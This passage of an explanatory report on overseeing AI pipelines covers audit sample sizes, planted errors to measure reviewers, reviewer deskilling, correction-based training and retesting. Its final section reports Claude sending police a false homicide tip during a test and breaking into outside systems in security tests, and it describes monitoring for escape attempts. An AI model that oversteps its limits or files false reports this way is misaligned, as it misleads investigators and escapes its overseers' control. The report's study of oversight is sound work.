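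The estimate of 70 hidden errors is rough because it comes from nine errors in a sample of 115. The true error rate among the agreed cases could plausibly be from 3% to 14%. Only one scheduler judged the cases, and Wang notes that people generally contact fewer caregivers than the models do, even when every caregiver suits the shift. Some of the seven wrong approvals may therefore be matters of preference. These two models also probably share more errors than most pairs, because one learned from the other's decisions.

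### How many cases to audit

An audit that finds no errors doesn't show that there are none. If a share p of the agreed cases is wrong, the chance that n randomly chosen cases contain no error is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which that chance falls to 5%. For 300 cases,

(1 − p)³⁰⁰ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.0099

If the firm checks 300 cases and finds no errors, it can be 95% confident that the error rate is below about 1%. With no errors in n cases, this upper bound is approximately 3/n, so a bound of 0.1% takes about 3,000 cases without an error. One error among 300 cases raises the bound to about 1.6%, and two raise it to about 2.1%.

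Even a 1% error rate may be too high, because a pipeline that pays 850 invoices a day without review could pay eight or nine wrong ones each day. Auditing 300 invoices would take ten hours at 120 seconds each, Gosmar and Zenezini's figure for processing an invoice by hand.

The firm can get more from those hours by taking larger samples where hidden errors are more likely, since the weighting corrects for the uneven sampling. In Kota's test, for example, unanimous answers were wrong far more often when the models' confidence was low.

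The bound also assumes that the auditor recognises every error. If the auditor catches only 60% of them, 300 apparently clean cases give a bound of about 1.7%. The firm therefore also has to measure how many errors the auditor catches.

### Measuring reviewers with planted errors

Airports have long tested their security screeners with software called threat image projection. It adds a picture of a weapon or bomb to the X-ray image of a real passenger's bag, then shows the screener whether they caught it. Managers get a catch rate for each screener without anyone carrying a weapon through the airport.

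An invoice desk can do the same by taking invoices that someone has already verified, changing one detail in each and mixing them into the review queue. Software must block payment of these invoices. The planted errors should copy mistakes the pipeline has made. Dissanayake and colleagues found that some silent defects are much easier to catch than others, so an easy set of planted errors would make the reviewers look better than they are. The firm should also include some unchanged verified invoices to measure the false correction rate.

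People miss a larger share of errors when errors are rare. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches*, had people look for tools among other objects in a picture. They missed 7% of the tools when half the pictures contained one, 16% when a tenth did and 30% when only one in a hundred did.

The effect also occurs among specialists at work. For *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It* (2013), Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to a hospital's normal workload over nine months. Radiologists missed 30% of the cancers. When six radiologists later read the same images in a session where half showed cancer, they missed 12%. A training-day test full of errors therefore probably overstates how many errors a reviewer will catch in ordinary work.

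People who rarely find anything seem to need stronger evidence before they report something. Planting more errors can counter this, but it may also make reviewers object to more correct work, and the extra alertness may fade once it stops. A firm that wants to know its normal catch rate should plant errors rarely, as Evans and colleagues did. A firm that plants them often to keep reviewers alert should keep doing so and watch the false correction rate.

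Participants in these studies searched for objects in images, so the size of the effect may differ for contracts or code. The risk is probably greatest in audits of agreed cases, where errors are rarest. If the auditor misses 30% of errors, the upper bound on the error rate from 300 clean cases rises from 1% to about 1.4%.

### What a low override rate means

The override rate is the share of reviewed outputs that the reviewer changes. It can be low because the models are good or because the reviewer isn't paying attention. The invented figures below show two invoice desks with the same override rate, and assume that neither reviewer makes false corrections.

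| | Good models | Inattentive reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Invoices reviewed | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Wrong invoices among them | 20 | 100 |
| Catch rate | 60% | 12% |
| Invoices the reviewer changes | 12 | 12 |
| Wrong invoices left | 8 | 88 |
| Planted errors caught, out of 50 | 30 | 6 |

In normal operation, a manager can see only that each reviewer changed 12 invoices. By planting errors, the manager can learn that one reviewer catches 60% of them and the other 12%. Dividing the number of real errors each reviewer found by their catch rate gives an estimated total of 12/0.60 = 20 real errors at one desk and 12/0.12 = 100 at the other. The estimate is sound only if the planted errors are as hard to find as the real ones.

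In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi also treat a falling rate of disagreement as a possible sign that reviewers are deferring to the AI. They suggest tracking whether reviews get shorter while approvals stay the same, and whether reviewers ask for more evidence when more is at stake. These signals are easy to collect but harder to interpret. For example, in the experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues, people caught the most defects on the task where they spent the least time.

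Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that all such monitoring is a form of workplace surveillance. Reviewers may also learn to satisfy the measure without reviewing carefully. If a firm judges them by review time, for example, they can leave a case open while they do something else.

### Whether supervising AI wears away skill

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi argue that "oversight degrades the overseer". They extend Bainbridge's point about lost practice to the skills people need to judge an agent's work, such as gathering evidence and weighing alternatives. Newcomers may never acquire those skills.

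The paper adds that poor oversight could reinforce itself. Developers often use reviewers' approvals to train or evaluate their models. If tired reviewers approve anything that reads smoothly, training may reward smooth summaries over accurate ones, which would make later errors harder to notice.

Much of the paper's evidence on lost skill comes from people's own accounts and from activities other than supervising agents, such as writing essays with a language model. This evidence supports the concern but doesn't show how far a reviewer's catch rate falls after a year of supervising agents. Anthropic's testers also refused fewer dangerous commands over time, but this happened within single sessions, so approval fatigue explains it better than lost skill does.

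Critics may reply that people will adapt, as they did to search engines. Mitchell and colleagues answer that a search engine returns a page for the user to judge, while an agent takes a series of actions that the user must authorise along the way. This difference makes the new task harder, but people may still be able to learn it.

Better explanations and logs would help but would not solve the problem, contrary to another objection. According to the paper, explanations can themselves mislead, and no display can cure exhaustion after a long session. Until models are nearly perfect, improvement may make the remaining errors harder to catch, because reviewers will see them less often. This weighs against a third objection, that oversight will become unnecessary as models improve.

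The most direct evidence of a decline comes from medicine. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist Deskilling Risk after Exposure to Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that had begun using AI to highlight possible growths in the bowel. In examinations they performed without AI, the doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of patients in the three months before the centres introduced AI and in 22.4% in the three months after.

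The fall is unlikely to be due to chance, but the study compared two periods and did not randomly assign doctors to use AI, so patients or workloads may have differed. Three months is also a short time to lose a skill built over thousands of examinations. Doctors who had grown used to the software's prompts may have looked less carefully without them, and that habit might be quick to reverse. The finding is a good reason to test reviewers without AI from time to time, but a weak basis for predicting how much skill they will lose.

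Some skills also last better than others. Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014) tested airline pilots in a simulator for *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*. The pilots could still scan their instruments and control the aircraft by hand, even if they rarely practised. They had more trouble keeping track of their position without a map display, deciding what to do next and recognising failed instruments. For an invoice desk, this suggests testing whether staff can still work out what a contract requires, since they may still read figures quickly long after that ability has faded.

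### Remedies and the evidence for them

Mitchell and colleagues list many remedies but don't test them. The table sets the main ones beside evidence from other studies.

| Remedy | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Plant errors and tell reviewers what they missed | Feedback preceded a rise from 28% to 51% in silent defects caught, but the experiment had no comparison group |
| Do some work without AI | Bainbridge recommended it for plant operators, but it has had little direct testing with AI reviewers |
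| Take breaks and rotate reviewers | Older experiments found that attention to quiet displays fades within about half an hour, but reviewing documents is a different task |
| Judge before seeing the models' answers | Results are mixed, and a wrong first answer can be hard to give up |
| Keep reviewers from benefiting when they approve | Sensible as a safeguard against bias, but the paper reports no trial |

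Planted errors and audits should probably come first, because they reveal a decline even if the reviewer doesn't notice it. The firm can then use them to see whether the other remedies improve the catch rate. The ten hours spent on a blind audit of 300 invoices also give staff practice at working without AI. A missed planted error is a reason to offer a break or retraining. Punishing reviewers for misses gives them an incentive to object to everything.

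### Learning from corrections

A firm can learn from each correction where its models went wrong, and if it uses this information it may need fewer corrections later. Zavattari, Tommasi and Prencipe (2026) tried this in *Human Interventions as Labels* with small agents that asked needless questions. In a typical task, the user asked an agent to send the draft addressed to Sam. Only one draft matched, but the agent often asked which one the user meant.

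Whenever an overseer had to step in, the researchers recorded the model's internal activity just before it asked the question. They used these records to train a probe that detects when the model is about to ask. A second probe detects whether the model represents the request as clear. If the model is about to ask about a request it represents as clear, software adjusts the model's internal activity so that it acts instead.

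The researchers tested this on two small models. On gemma-2-2b, it cut the overseer's simulated workload by 63%. The table shows the results for Qwen2.5-3B in three runs of 200 new requests each, including a comparison where they simply told the model not to ask unnecessary questions.

| | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interventions with no change | 67 | 65 | 72 |
| Interventions with the instruction | 80 | 66 | 82 |
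| Interventions with the adjustment | 9 | 0 | 2 |
| All failures with no change | 91 | 86 | 95 |
| All failures with the adjustment | 24 | 17 | 16 |

The overseer watched only some of the requests, so the bottom two rows are a better measure of the improvement. A firm that counted only interventions could see the count fall and conclude that the model had improved, when the overseer had just stopped watching.

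With the adjustment, the agent more often acted without asking when a request really was ambiguous (28 times across the three runs, instead of 19). Sending the wrong draft is usually worse than asking a needless question, but the study's main measure counts the two errors equally.

The test conditions were also very different from those of a business pipeline. The overseer was a software rule that had the right answer in advance, and the tasks were one line long. Only five of the 13 model families considered were suitable for the study. Two people, one of them the paper's first author, checked the results. On a sample where interventions fell by 87% as measured by the rule, the other checker judged the fall to be 81%, so the reduction doesn't seem to come from the rule itself. But the method, like other uses of probes, needs access to a model's internal activity.

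Ordinary further training on the corrections is more widely available. It met all the study's targets in nine of ten runs on the four model families other than Qwen. On Qwen it failed in all three runs, because the model also stopped asking 11 to 14 of about 100 useful questions. A firm that trains a model on corrections should therefore test it on cases where the old behaviour was right. The firm should also audit the corrections first, since a reviewer's mistakes would become part of the training.

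Fixing a fault may not require training. In earlier tests, Zavattari and colleagues found that agents repeated a question the user had already answered in 45% to 67% of cases. The agents' input did not include their earlier questions. When the researchers added the earlier question, the repetition stopped in both models tested. Checking an agent's input takes little effort, so it should come before any change to the model.

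### When to test the pipeline again

A firm should repeat its qualification test, such as READY's test on held-out cases, after any change that could affect the result. Such changes include a new model version, new instructions, a new kind of document, a redesigned review screen and a change of reviewers. Even small changes can matter. In the home-care system, changing one line of the instructions raised the number of approved caregivers from 2 to 40 out of the same 49.

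Before replacing a model, a firm can compare the new model's decisions with those recorded from the old one, but it also needs to know how consistent the old one was. When Wang reran GPT-5.4-nano on 150 of its own past cases, it gave the same answer only 72.7% of the time. The smaller replacement matched the recorded decisions 91.3% of the time. A firm that required 95% agreement would have rejected the replacement, even though it matched the recorded decisions more often than the original model did.

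Agreement with the model in use doesn't show that either model is right. Measured against the scheduler's judgment, the two had similar overall accuracy, 88.8% for the replacement and 86.6% for the model in use. But the replacement wrongly excluded fewer of the caregivers the scheduler would have contacted (2.4%, down from 9.8%) and wrongly approved more of those the scheduler would have rejected (27.3%, up from 19.9%). A firm that switched would therefore have to move some of its review from rejected caregivers to approved ones.

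The firm should also test on a schedule, because suppliers redesign their invoices, fraudsters change their methods and reviewers get tired. A fall in the catch rate on planted errors, or a rise in errors among audited cases, is a reason to test at once.

### The cost of finding out late

Anthropic gives an example of late detection in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026). During a test on 18 July 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5 had to invent and perform tasks on randomly chosen web pages. One was a Philadelphia police page about an unsolved murder. Claude filled in the witness form and falsely suggested that it might have seen someone matching a description.

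During a test, Claude sent Philadelphia police a false homicide tip. Its instructions ruled out logging in, making purchases and submitting anything destructive, but not submitting forms (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip*, 2026). Anthropic found the tip in its test logs on 28 September, 72 days after Claude sent it (Novaknown, *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive*, 2026), and told the police on 7 October (CBS News, *Philadelphia police say website received "false homicide tip" from Anthropic AI*, 2026).

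By luck, the police site's software had marked the tip as spam, so it never reached investigators and did little harm. Otherwise, they could have spent weeks on a false lead before Anthropic knew to withdraw it. The police called the delay unacceptable. The late discovery has also held up legitimate work, because Anthropic has turned off live internet access in all its internal tests until it can confirm that its monitoring catches such behaviour.

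A search can also miss an incident because it leaves out relevant records. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes cases in which Claude broke into outside systems during security tests that should have had no internet access. The company scanned about 141,000 records and found three incidents. In August it realised that the scan had left out some tests with internet access, and these contained a fourth incident, from January. It then ran a simple filter over about 481 million records, had Claude examine the 9.2 million it picked out, and found no other incidents as serious. An audit of an invoice pipeline likewise has to draw its sample from every invoice the firm paid, including those that staff think are safe.

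Checking sooner can shorten the delay. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes an automated check that looks for attempts to escape a test environment and for unexpected internet access. When it finds either, it blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person. This check might not have stopped the false police tip, because Claude was supposed to have internet access in that test. To prevent such actions, a firm has to decide in advance which actions need permission, including ordinary-looking ones such as submitting a form.

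How soon the firm finds errors that no check blocks depends on when it audits. Suppose a model update makes 2% of the 850 unreviewed invoices a day wrong, or 17 a day. If the firm audits 300 invoices at the end of a month of 20 working days, it will have paid 340 wrong invoices by then. If it instead audits 15 a day, which is the same amount of work, it finds its first error after about 50 audited invoices on average, or just over three days. By then it will have paid about 57 wrong invoices. This reduction depends on the auditor recognising the error and on someone investigating it the same day.
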